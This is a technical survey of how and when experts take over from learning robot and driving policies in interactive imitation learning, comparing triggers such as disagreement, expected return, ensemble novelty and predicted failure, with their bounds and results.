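A human who waits to see whether the robot recovers may take over too late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give several reasons for late takeovers. The expert may be distracted, small errors may go unnoticed until they add up, and an expert who has seen the learner improve may trust it to correct itself. In their driving experiments, delays occurred naturally, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

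If a robot drifts off a path and the expert intervenes just before it hits a tree, the recorded correction shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. HG-DAgger trains only on the expert's steps, so it has no correction for the original mistake. Methods that treat every step without a takeover as good can do more damage, because they mark the drift as acceptable in the data.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with HG-DAgger on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. People can't control this robot well enough to correct it, so the expert was a program. It added up the squared differences between its actions and the learner's over a window of recent steps, and took over when the total exceeded a limit. A higher limit delayed the takeover. Each condition used the same amount of expert data.

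| Expert's delay | Reward after training | Termination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

The experiment isolates the effect of delay, but its timing comes from a formula and does not show how long real supervisors wait.

In LfDI (Learning from Delayed Intervention), the expert grades each delay afterwards on a four-point scale. Grade 1 means the expert stepped in after a minor mistake, and grade 4 means the car had already crashed or the expert could no longer save it. Giving a grade is easier than saying exactly when the mistake began, which people often can't judge.

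The grades let the program compare stretches of driving. If the expert tolerated errors up to level 3 before taking over, the errors in that stretch added up to more than 3. If another stretch had a tolerance of 2 and no takeover, its errors stayed below 2, so the first stretch was worse. If the second stretch had a tolerance of 4 instead, the program can't tell which was worse. The program uses many such comparisons to learn a cost for each action in each state, including actions long before the takeover. It also learns from deliberately altered expert actions, setting the cost of each to the size of the alteration. The program then trains the policy to copy the expert where the expert acted and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

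Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks. Each failure rate is the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Failures, HG-DAgger | Failures, LfDI | Result, HG-DAgger | Result, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% | distance 510 | distance 928 |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% | 61% completed | 72% completed |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% | 52% completed | 51% completed |

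Some of the highway gain came from extra runs without supervision, in which every crash counted as grade 4. Without those runs, LfDI failed 50% of the time, still far less often than HG-DAgger. Failures also rose, from 34% to 58%, when the researchers replaced the experts' own grades with the tolerance they had asked the experts to aim for. An older method, EIL, which penalises the steps just before a takeover and treats earlier ones as good, failed in every highway run.

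A takeover can also come too early to be useful as training data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had an expert program take over at six fixed points in a drawer task, using the same number of expert actions each time. The trained policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert took over immediately and in 78% when it took over at step 80. Immediate takeovers used much of the data on parts the learner could already do.

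### Simulated supervisors can favour the wrong method

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often develop training methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether using simulated supervisors changes which method looks best. Four people supervised six training methods on two tasks, and the researchers repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. Only the simulated supervisor based on recent progress produced the same ranking as the people. The one that reacted to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people. The group was small, but the results show that a method's apparent advantage can depend on an unrealistic assumption about when supervisors intervene.

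The same problem affects comparisons between human and machine gates. Zhao and colleagues' machine gate led to the highest success after training in 13 of 15 simulated settings, ahead of a "human-gated" method in most of them. But that method used a rule that triggered a takeover only after a failure. Real supervisors often step in sooner, as the beginners in the tunnel experiment did, so these results do not show that the program times takeovers better than a person.

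### Choosing an arrangement

A human gate suits a single robot in sessions short enough for a person to watch closely, especially when the dangers are hard to specify. The supervisor should know the robot well, and problems must develop slowly enough for the supervisor to react. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

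The balance can change during training. In the user study in *MILE* (2025), people who could take over at any time did so at a rate of about 30–40%. A supervisor this busy wastes little time watching. But in Ai and colleagues' experiments, the time under human control per episode fell by 72% over four rounds, so by the end the supervisor mostly watched a robot that needed no help. A project like this could start with a human gate and switch to a machine gate as takeovers become rare.

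A program is the better choice for a large group of robots, for long runs with few failures, and for dangers that develop faster than a person can react. It needs a measurable warning sign that appears early enough for the expert to act. If the expert is a person, the warning must also leave them time to turn to the robot and understand the situation.

The two can also be combined, so that the program asks for help and the person may take over at any time. Kelly and colleagues discuss an early example from 2009, Confidence-Based Autonomy, but warn that frequent requests can cause control to switch back and forth in a way that disturbs the human's steering. In the tunnel experiment, most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, though those with more experience were more willing to step in unasked. The outdoor robot experiment also supports alerting a person who makes the final decision,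 provided the alerts are well chosen.

When either the program or the person can start a takeover, it is useful to record which one did, because the takeovers that only the person started include some where the program missed a danger. But the person can protect only the robot they are watching. If one supervisor answers calls from ten robots, the program's cutoff should be strict enough to keep the other nine safe without the supervisor's help.

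## Triggers based on disagreement or expected return

The simplest thing for a machine gate to measure is disagreement, the difference between what the learner is about to do and what the expert would do in the same state. Measuring it requires no reward, and an expert that is itself a program can report its choice at every step. But a learner can differ from its expert without being wrong, so several later methods estimate how much the difference would lower the expected return and give the expert control only when that loss is large.

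### Predicting disagreement

DAgger asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner visits, which exhausts a human driver. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the number of questions with a method called SafeDAgger. It trains a second neural network, the *safety policy*, to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's. The expert does not have to answer first. The switch is

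T(s) = 1 if the safety policy predicts that (π(s) − π_E(s))² > τ, otherwise T(s) = 0.

Steering runs from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, or 0.05 squared, so the cutoff is a steering difference of 0.05, which is 2.5% of the full range. Zhang and Cho chose it so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe, meaning only that the learner's and expert's steering differed by more than the cutoff. The rule does not include braking.

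The safety policy's task is easier than the learner's. It does not need to determine the exact steering angle, and distinguishing a crowded road from an empty one may be enough. In sample images, it seemed to react to other cars and sharp bends.

Training starts with two sets of recordings of the expert, one for the learner and one for the safety policy. In each later round, the learner drives, and the switch decides when the expert takes over. The program keeps only the states where the safety policy predicted disagreement, labels them with the expert's actions, and retrains both networks. The safety policy needs retraining because the states that are difficult for the learner change as it improves.

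The tests used a racing simulator with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a hand-written program that knew the exact positions of the road and the other cars, while the learner saw only the camera image. After behaviour cloning alone, the learner already drove perfectly with the switch on. The expert controlled 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic, and its share fell in later rounds. After three rounds the learner drove perfectly without the switch. Plain DAgger improved more slowly. It trained on the same number of examples, picked at random from up to 390,000 per round, so the faster improvement with the switch came from which states the examples covered.

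Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. A human expert would need at least that much notice. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* also uses a trigger that decides whether to call the human without knowing what the human would do. Once the human has taken over, a separate test compares the human's action with the agent's to decide whether the human should continue.

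### How EGPO measures disagreement

EGPO's switch executes the learner's action a if its probability under the expert's policy, π_E(a|s), is at least p_min. Otherwise, the expert acts.

This measure accounts for how much the expert's own choices vary. Suppose p_min is 0.05 and the expert's steering angle follows a bell curve. Because the angle is continuous, π_E(a|s) is the height of that curve. In a narrow gap, where the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the switch permits angles within about 0.30 of the expert's average. On an open road, where the standard deviation is 0.5, it permits every angle between −1 and 1 if the average is straight ahead.

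An expert's training also affects how much its actions vary, regardless of how dangerous the situation is. When Xue and colleagues ran EGPO with an expert whose actions varied less than the usual expert's, the switch rejected more of the learner's actions, and the learner performed very poorly.

Peng and colleagues give a bound on the danger during training. Let f be the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's next action is unsafe. Let K be the size of the largest set of actions that the switch permits in any state. If U is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps under the mixed policy, then

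U ≤ f/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/p_min + γK/(1 − γ)).

The paper's main text misprints the middle term as 1/n. The appendix has the correct term, 1/η, where η is the paper's symbol for p_min.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the expert's own mistakes. The term 1/p_min accounts for unsafe actions that the switch permits. The expert would choose each permitted action with probability at least p_min, and it chooses an unsafe one with probability at most f, so the unsafe permitted actions have a total size of at most f/p_min. The last term accounts for the expert's later mistakes in the states that permitted actions lead to.

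If an expert errs once in 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.99, K = 1 and p_min = 0.05, the expert alone has a discounted total of at most 0.01 unsafe steps. The bound for the mixed policy is 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 1.2, which is 120 times the bound for the expert alone. Raising p_min to 0.5 lowers the mixed policy's bound only to 1.02, unless the stricter cutoff also makes K smaller.

Another weakness of the theorem is that it assumes the expert is almost always safe in every state, even when the car is sliding towards a barrier and no driver could stop it. The proof also assumes that the learner's π(a|s) never exceeds 1. This is true when the learner chooses between discrete actions, but a probability density over steering angles can exceed 1, so the proof does not strictly cover the driving experiments.

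### EGPO in simulated driving

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road networks with traffic, cones and broken-down cars. The learner trained on 100 scenes for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and then drove in 50 new scenes without the expert. In the table, cost is the number of collisions per episode.

| Method | Success in new scenes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
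| The expert itself | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| EGPO with all rewards set to zero | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for collisions, no expert | 0.68 | 8.68 |
| DAgger | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| EGPO with a distance rule as its switch | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The learner almost matched the expert's success rate and had fewer collisions. Behaviour cloning's low cost is less impressive because its car averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's.

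The comparison with the distance rule is the most direct evidence about the trigger, because the rest of the method stayed the same. Under that rule, which called the expert whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, success fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Peng and colleagues think hand-written rules cannot cover every dangerous situation, but they tested only one, and a better rule might have narrowed the gap.

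The cutoff, p_min, also affects performance. At p_min = 0 the expert never acts, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Above 0.05, performance fell as p_min rose, because the learner had less freedom to explore. EGPO also penalizes the learner for causing takeovers more often than a set limit. At p_min = 1 the expert supplied all the data, and this penalty grew so large that it damaged training.

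Peng and colleagues also repeated the training with weaker experts, which completed only 60% or 30% of their drives. These experts led to more collisions during training and to worse learners. Peng and colleagues attribute this to half-trained experts intervening erratically, which confuses the learner.

In a small experiment on a single map, a person supervised the learner and took over with a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps, the learner completed 90% of its test drives and the person completed 95%. Behaviour cloning on 15,000 steps of the person's own driving completed none. The learner accumulated a cost of about 6 during training, while two methods without a human accumulated 285 or more. This result supports EGPO's training method but not its switch, because the person decided when to take over instead of the probability rule.

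### When the expert is too cautious

A learner trained by EGPO can come close to the performance of a strong expert, but the switch makes it hard to outperform a weak one. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The cautious expert gives overtaking a very low probability, so the switch rejects every attempt. Their images from MetaDrive show the car staying behind the slower vehicle under a disagreement rule.

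Xue and colleagues analysed a slightly different disagreement rule, which checks how probable the expert's actions are under the learner's policy:

T(s) = 1 if the average of log π(a|s), over the expert's actions a, is below ℓ, otherwise T(s) = 0.

Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy from the start of a run. Their Theorem 3.3 places the return of the mixed policy in a band around the expert's:

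J(π_b) differs from J(π_E) by at most B, where B = √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √(H − ℓ) / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest possible reward, β is the weighted intervention rate, and H is the entropy of the expert's policy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. The paper prints the middle term of the theorem as J(π_E), which makes the statement trivial, but the proof shows that the term should be J(π_b).

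Xue and colleagues conclude from the upper limit that a poor expert holds the mixed policy back, but the limit is far too loose to support this. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, β = 0.2, ℓ = −1 and an expert that chooses evenly between two actions (so H is 0.69), B is about 14,700, while the highest possible return is 100. The proof also gives H the wrong sign, but correcting it only lowers B to about 6,300. The case against the disagreement rule therefore depends on the overtaking example and on experiments. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* gives newer bounds for a switch of this kind, with the extra assumption that the learner gives every action at least some fixed probability.

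### Comparing expected returns

TS2C, Xue and colleagues' own method, asks how much return the learner's action would lose. Write V_E and Q_E for the value functions of the expert's policy. The basic rule is

T(s) = 1 if V_E(s) − (average of Q_E(s, a) over the learner's actions a) > ε, otherwise T(s) = 0.

Suppose the expert can expect a return of 50 by staying behind a slow vehicle. If the learner pulls out to overtake on a clear road and the expert drives from there, the expected return is 52. The learner's action doesn't lower the expected return, so the learner keeps control, even though the expert would never have pulled out. If a lorry is coming the other way, the expected return after pulling out might be 20, and the loss of 30 triggers a takeover.

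Both terms assume that the expert drives from the next step onwards, so the rule evaluates one action at a time and does not measure how well the learner would do alone. This is a problem for manoeuvres that bring a benefit only when completed. If the cautious expert would respond to the start of an overtake by dropping back into lane, Q_E includes a little lost time and no gain. The learner can then overtake only if each step of the manoeuvre lowers the expected return by less than ε.

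The tolerance also determines the guarantee:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_E) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ).

With β = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the mixed policy's return can fall short of the expert's by at most 0.8 × 0.1/0.01 = 8. The highest return is 100 if rewards are at most 1. Here β should be the discounted share of steps that the expert controls, because the tolerance ε applies equally to every step the learner controls, however much the two policies disagree there. The paper uses the weighted intervention rate instead. Its appendix restates the theorem without the factor 1 − β, which gives a limit of 10.

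The theorem sets no matching upper limit, so it allows the mixed policy to outperform the expert. The possible loss also grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example, while the disagreement bound grows with the square, which is 10,000. But the guarantee was weak at the settings Xue and colleagues used in MetaDrive. With ε = 1.2 and the expert in control for less than 5% of steps, it allows a discounted loss of at least 114. EGPO's strong expert earned an undiscounted return of only about 392 per episode in the same simulator.

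To include safety, TS2C subtracts w times the cost of collisions from the reward. If C is the expected discounted cost, the guarantee becomes

C(π_b) ≤ C(π_E) + (1 − β)ε/(w(1 − γ)) + (J(π_b) − J(π_E))/w.

The last term allows more collisions if the mixed policy earns more reward than the expert. With w = 10 and the numbers above, the tolerance allows 0.8 of extra cost, and every 10 points of extra reward allow 1 more. A designer who wants a firmer limit has to raise w, which makes the switch less likely to allow risky gains such as a tight overtake.

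### Tests with strong, medium and weak experts

TS2C must learn Q_E before the switch can work. The expert first drives for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so it reaches a wider range of states. Ten neural networks then learn to estimate Q_E from these data. During the learner's training, the switch fires if the networks' average estimate of the learner's loss exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of their estimates for the learner's action exceeds 2.5, which suggests that the data do not cover the situation.

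Xue and colleagues took strong, medium and weak experts from different stages of the same training run. Within 200,000 steps, TS2C's learner reached about the same performance in new MetaDrive scenes whichever expert it trained with. It outperformed the medium and weak experts, while EGPO's learner stayed close to the level of those two experts. TS2C also had fewer collisions during training than EGPO. As the learner improved, takeovers quickly became rare under TS2C but remained frequent under EGPO, because EGPO's learner still acted differently from the expert.

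EGPO and TS2C differ in more than their switches, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the trigger caused the difference in results. Xue and colleagues also ran TS2C with a disagreement rule in place of the value rule, and it performed poorly. Removing the ten-network estimate also worsened performance, while changing the variance cutoff had little effect.

EGPO's disagreement trigger beat TS2C in one simple task, Pendulum, where the learner controls a single number. Xue and colleagues explain that the best action there is close to the imperfect expert's, so small corrections are enough. EGPO struggled in Hopper and Walker, two simulated walking robots with several joints, where good actions can be far from the expert's.

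### Acting where the choice matters most

An older method uses the expert's value estimates without looking at the learner at all. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a teacher program that could tell a learner what to do only a limited number of times. Their Importance Advising measures how much is at stake in a state:

I(s) = max Q_E(s, a) − min Q_E(s, a), over all actions a.

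The teacher gives advice when I(s) reaches a cutoff, until the budget runs out. If a Pac-Man teacher expects 2,000 points from going left, 1,980 from going up and 1,500 from walking into a ghost, the importance is 2,000 − 1,500 = 500, so advice is likely. But if the learner was already going up, the advice gains only 20 points. A value trigger such as TS2C's would use that 20-point difference and could leave the learner in control.

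The three kinds of trigger can give different answers in the same situation, even with sensible cutoffs.

| Situation | Disagreement | Lost return | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner crosses an empty car park on a different line from the expert's | take over | leave | leave |
| The learner brakes for a queue of cars, as the expert would | leave | leave | take over |
| The learner overtakes safely where the expert would follow | take over | leave | take over |
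| The learner accelerates towards the queue | take over | take over | take over |

In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man tests, the teacher could advise 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving advice for important states worked slightly better than using it all at the start. Advising only when the state was important and the learner was about to choose differently from the teacher worked better still. This rule requires the teacher to know the learner's action in advance, so the learner must announce it or the teacher must predict it from the learner's past behaviour. For one type of learner, prediction worked as well as announcement, although only 79% of the predictions were correct.

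The effects were smaller in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Single actions matter less there, and the teacher predicted only about half of the learner's actions correctly. In Pac-Man, teachers with a cruder description of the game helped learners with a better one, and those learners later outperformed their teachers. This worked only when the advice targeted mistakes, and advice based on importance alone gave no significant benefit.

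Xue and colleagues included Importance Advising in their driving tests, where it did worse than TS2C with medium and weak experts. A car has infinitely many possible actions, so they estimated the range of Q_E from ten actions sampled from the expert's policy. A competent expert rarely proposes a disastrous action, so this version probably underestimates that range and may not be a fair test of the original idea.

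*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions (2026)* reverses the roles and has a program override a human chess player. It sets the probability of an override in each position to maximise the player's expected result, within a budget that keeps overrides below a fixed share of moves.

### Whether the learner can use the help

TS2C's calculation assumes that the expert continues after the next action. In practice control soon returns to the learner, which may not be able to finish what the expert started. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, prove an identity that uses the learner's own value function, Q:

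J(π_b) − J(π) = expected sum, over all takeovers, of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action).

Here each takeover lasts one step, and J is the expected total return of an episode. Suppose an expert driver pulls out to overtake and then hands over to a learner that cannot judge the gap ahead. The expert's value Q_E for pulling out is high because the expert would complete the manoeuvre. The learner's Q for pulling out is low because the learner has to complete it instead, so the takeover makes the outcome worse.

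Zhang and colleagues trained language-model agents using a trigger based on disagreement. A stronger model, the teacher, scores each action the learner proposes and replaces those in which it has too little confidence. The designer chooses a target intervention rate, which falls during training, and the program calculates the cutoff from recent scores. At a target of 10%, the teacher replaces roughly the tenth of actions in which it has least confidence. Setting a target rate avoids having to find a suitable p_min for every task, but it also means that the teacher intervenes at about that rate even when the learner makes hardly any serious mistakes.

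A controlled test on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, measured the effect of a single takeover. The learner alone succeeded in about 14% of tasks. One takeover at a step where the teacher had low confidence raised this to 26%, while one at a random step raised it to 16%. Neither model learned during the test. By the identity, these gains of 12 and 2 percentage points are the average value of a takeover at each kind of step. Disagreement with a much stronger teacher can therefore indicate where help is valuable, even though the trigger does not estimate value.

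The identity holds for any trigger, so it does not guarantee an improvement. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that replacements help on average. An agent can also get stuck while each of its actions looks reasonable to the teacher. *DASH-OPD* (2026), another method for language-model agents, accumulates evidence of disagreement over several turns and has a separate trigger for when the learner stops making progress.

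### Watching the trend in value

On a physical robot, a single low value estimate is a poor reason to take over. A gripper that is lining up a plug may look far from success for a moment and then finish the job. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a trigger that looks at recent progress. Their value V runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The score is

R_t = (1 − V_t) × (weighted sum of recent shortfalls),

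where a shortfall is the expected gain in V per step minus the actual gain, and older steps count for less. Suppose V should rise by 0.02 per step but has been flat for ten steps. Ignoring the weights, the shortfalls add up to 0.2. If V is 0.4, the score is 0.12, but if V is 0.9 and the task is nearly finished, it is only 0.02. A takeover follows when the score is high enough. This resembles the human supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, who stepped in when progress stalled.

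The trigger first calls an automatic recovery policy, which steers the robot towards a promising state from earlier runs, though a person can still take over. Deng and colleagues compared this method with HIL-SERL, in which the person decides when to take over, on five robot-arm tasks. Average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control was 14.6%, compared with 34.3%. Much of the reduction in human effort may come from the recovery policy rather than from better timing.

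Deng and colleagues also tested the switch on two of the tasks without calculating the trend, so that it reacted to momentary drops in value. Success fell from 95% to 85%, and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.9%. With 20 test attempts per task, the gap in success is only four attempts out of 40.

These value estimates come from recordings made before training and don't change as the learner improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a newer method from the same laboratory, updates its estimates during training. Before each stretch of movement, the program estimates the return from leaving the learner in control, from guiding the arm back to a successful demonstration, and from running a scripted routine for the task. It chooses the option with the highest estimate after subtracting a penalty for using help. It periodically leaves the learner unassisted to keep its estimate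 of the learner's ability current.

On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training. Across five tasks, the trained learner succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for the earlier method, and a person controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. The learner was less independent than that last figure suggests, because some form of help, mostly automatic, was in control for 56.04% of the steps.

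Lin and colleagues also replaced the value estimates with a random choice at fixed probabilities, keeping the same kinds of help. Success fell from 88.33% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Choosing by value therefore helped, but a learner with no help never succeeded, so on these tasks having a capable source of help mattered more than calling it at exactly the right moment.

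### What a value trigger needs

A value trigger needs a reward, or some other measure of success, to learn its estimates from. Xue and colleagues name this as TS2C's main limitation. Disagreement triggers can work without one, as EGPO did when its rewards were set to zero. Deng and colleagues needed to know which recorded attempts had succeeded, but they didn't need a hand-written score for each step. Their program labelled each step of a successful attempt by how far through the attempt it came, and gave every step of a failed attempt a value of 0.

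The estimates must also be accurate. If V_E and Q_E can each be wrong by up to δ, an action that seems to lose ε may actually lose up to ε + 2δ. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, errors of 0.1 raise the possible loss from 8 to 24. Deng and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated estimate can also trigger recovery too early or too late.

Both kinds of trigger are harder to build when the expert is a person. EGPO requires the expert's probability for every steering angle, which a person cannot state. A designer could instead record the person's actions and train a safety policy, as in SafeDAgger, to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the person's. TS2C would have to estimate Q_E from recordings of the person. Its 50,000 warm-up steps amount to nearly three hours of driving at the pace of the MetaDrive experiments.

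People are also imperfect experts. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. A switch that treats every disagreement with the human as a mistake by the robot would often replace the robot's action with one that is no better. *OHP-RL* (2026) instead compares the actions after the takeover, and lets the human's action strongly influence training only where its estimated value is higher than that of the learner's current choice.

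If the expert is strong and the task has no usable reward, disagreement is the more practical trigger. An expected-return trigger is worth the extra work when the expert is mediocre or overcautious and the designer can measure success. Its return estimates are least reliable in states the expert never visited, which a learner is likely to reach. TS2C's variance test is meant for these states, but ten networks trained on the same data can all produce similar wrong estimates, in which case the switch leaves the learner in control.

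## Triggers based on unfamiliar states or likely failure

A variance test like TS2C's needs neither a reward nor the expert's answer when run on the learner's own networks.

### How an ensemble detects an unfamiliar state

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same job. The designer trains each copy of the policy on its own random sample of the expert's data, drawn with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. The copies choose nearly the same action in states that the data cover well, because they have all learned from similar examples. Their actions spread out in states unlike any in the data, where no training examples constrain them.

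Suppose five copies of a driving policy choose steering angles of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 on a familiar straight. The variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.00004. On a gravel track that is not in the data, they choose −0.40, 0.00, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The mean is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.092, or 2,300 times as large. Any cutoff between the two variances gives the expert control on the gravel and leaves the learner in control on the straight.

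### EnsembleDAgger

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined this test with the disagreement rule behind SafeDAgger. The learner's action is the ensemble's average, ā, and the expert's is a_E:

T(s) = 1 if the variance exceeds χ or ‖ā − a_E‖² exceeds τ, otherwise T(s) = 0.

They call the variance *doubt*, the term that Kelly and colleagues later used in HG-DAgger, and the difference from the expert *discrepancy*.

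A car can tolerate a larger steering error in the middle of an empty road than beside a wall. An ideal switch would therefore tighten τ near danger, but the program has no information about where the dangers are. Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep their distance from danger, so a state unlike the expert's is more likely to be dangerous. Under that assumption, doubt is a rough measure of how close the danger is.

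They first compared the two halves of the rule on a simulated pendulum, adjusting the cutoffs so that each half let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt rule let the learner act in states close to the training data, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered states. Some of these were in dangerous regions where the learner's action happened to match the expert's, and a chance match in one state doesn't show that the learner can handle the next.

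Experiments on the simulated half-cheetah tested five cutoffs for each rule. For the same loss of score while the expert and learner shared control, the doubt rule produced the better learner. Using both rules together always raised the score under shared control, but improved the learner at only one setting, and only slightly. The task has no strict definition of failure, so the score was used as a proxy for safety.

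*CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the full rule as needing the expert's action at every step. Using the doubt rule by itself avoids this, but it allows any action in a familiar state, however far that action is from the expert's.

### Uncertain value estimates

A reinforcement learner can apply the same idea to its estimates of Q. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a method called RCMP. One network has several sets of outputs, called heads, and each head makes its own estimate of every action's value. The uncertainty of a state is

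u(s) = average, over all actions a, of the variance of the heads' estimates of Q(s, a).

The learner follows the expert's advice when u(s) is above a cutoff and some of the advice budget is left. If five heads value an action at −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.176. If the other actions have similar variances, u(s) is above the cutoff of 0.11 that the team used in its first test. As training continues, the estimates converge and the learner stops asking for advice.

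Under Torrey and Taylor's Importance Advising, the teacher has to watch every step and may waste advice on states the learner has already mastered. RCMP avoids both problems because it uses only the learner's own estimates.

The first test was a small grid with holes to avoid, where the expert could advise for up to 700 steps. RCMP tied with Importance Advising for the best result and used less advice, while random advice did worse. In the video game Pong, RCMP had the highest total reward and again used the least advice. The Pong result comes from 20 runs per method, and the published error bands are only 60% confidence intervals.

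Da Silva and colleagues fixed the cutoffs in advance, at 0.11 for the grid and 0.1 for Pong. These cutoffs do not transfer between tasks. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so the same cutoff would trigger far more requests.

### Familiar states that are still difficult

Suppose a robot arm has to thread a ring over a peg. Every successful demonstration includes this moment, so the copies of the policy have plenty of data and choose almost the same movement. Because the variance is low, a novelty trigger leaves the learner in control, even if the movement is a few millimetres off and the ring catches on the peg. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails at such *bottlenecks*, where even the expert has to pass close to failure.

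ThriftyDAgger, the method of Hoque and colleagues, adds an estimate of whether the learner will succeed. Its novelty score is the variance across five copies of the policy, averaged over the parts of the action, such as movement, rotation and grip. Its second score comes from a value function for reaching the goal:

Q_G(s, a) is the expected value of γ^k, where k is the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal. An attempt that never reaches the goal counts as 0.

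In their peg task γ was 0.9999 and an attempt lasted at most 175 steps, so discounting removes less than 2% and Q_G is close to the probability of success. The risk score is

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_G(s, a).

The program learns Q_G from steps by both the human and the learner. If a stored step starts at the goal, the program moves the estimate towards 1. Otherwise it moves the estimate towards γ·Q_G(s′, π(s′)), the estimate for the next state if the learner acts there. High estimates therefore spread backwards from the goal. A state from which the learner keeps failing, such as one with the ring wedged against the peg, gets a low Q_G and a high risk. The method requires a test for whether the robot has reached the goal, but no hand-written reward for the steps on the way.

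A takeover starts when either score is too high:

T(s) = 1 if novelty(s) > n_max or risk(s, π(s)) > r_max.

### Setting the cutoffs from a budget

The designer chooses a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot may request help. The program sets n_max to the (1 − α) quantile of the novelty scores over all states the learner has visited, and r_max to the same quantile of the risk scores. It recalculates both after every episode.

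With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, the program sorts the novelty scores and places the cutoff so that the highest 100 lie above it. It does the same for risk. The rule would have triggered on 1% of past steps if the two sets of 100 are the same states, and on 2% if they don't overlap. A designer who wants at most 1% in total can use 0.005 for each score.

In the peg experiment, the novelty trigger fired on 1.15% of steps and the risk trigger on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both as approximately within the budget of 1%, but the total would be 1.94% if the two never fired on the same step. The actual total was probably lower, because the human took over 84 times while the learner controlled 5,847 steps, a rate of about 1.4%. This suggests that the triggers sometimes fired together.

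The budget also limits only the number of requests, not how long each takeover lasts. At α = 0.01, which could be misread as 1% of the human's time, the human controlled 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or 42%, because the average takeover lasted 49 steps.

A quantile has the advantage that only the order of the scores matters, so the takeovers stay the same if the program overestimates every chance of success by the same amount. But like the target rate in UOPD, a quantile doesn't account for how well the learner is doing overall.

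### Results on the peg task

A person controlled the simulated arm with a keyboard, and each interactive method began with the same 30 demonstrations. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The table's last column includes the demonstrations.

| Method | Success without help | Takeovers in training | Human steps in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 84 | 6,840 |
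| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 124 | 4,392 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 60 | 5,242 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 87 | 3,623 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 82 | 3,683 |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 334 | 4,227 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24/100 | none | 4,004 |

The 16-point lead over HG-DAgger has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 29 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the test attempts. But the interval reflects only variation in those attempts. The step counts add up to one training run per method, and another run or supervisor could give a different gap.

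A bigger problem for the comparison is that the methods had different amounts of human data. ThriftyDAgger's learner trained on 56% more human steps than HG-DAgger's, so its lead may come from longer takeovers rather than better timing. The same doubt applies to the version without the risk score, which had about half as much human data as the full method. The amount of data does not explain every difference, however, since behaviour cloning had more data than LazyDAgger and succeeded half as often.

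In a further test, the human remained available after training. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 18 without its risk score and only 12 without its novelty score, so the risk score alone often failed to trigger a request for help. A result of 20 out of 20 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The simulator also paused until the human pressed a key, so these tests did not show whether a warning would come early enough on a moving robot.

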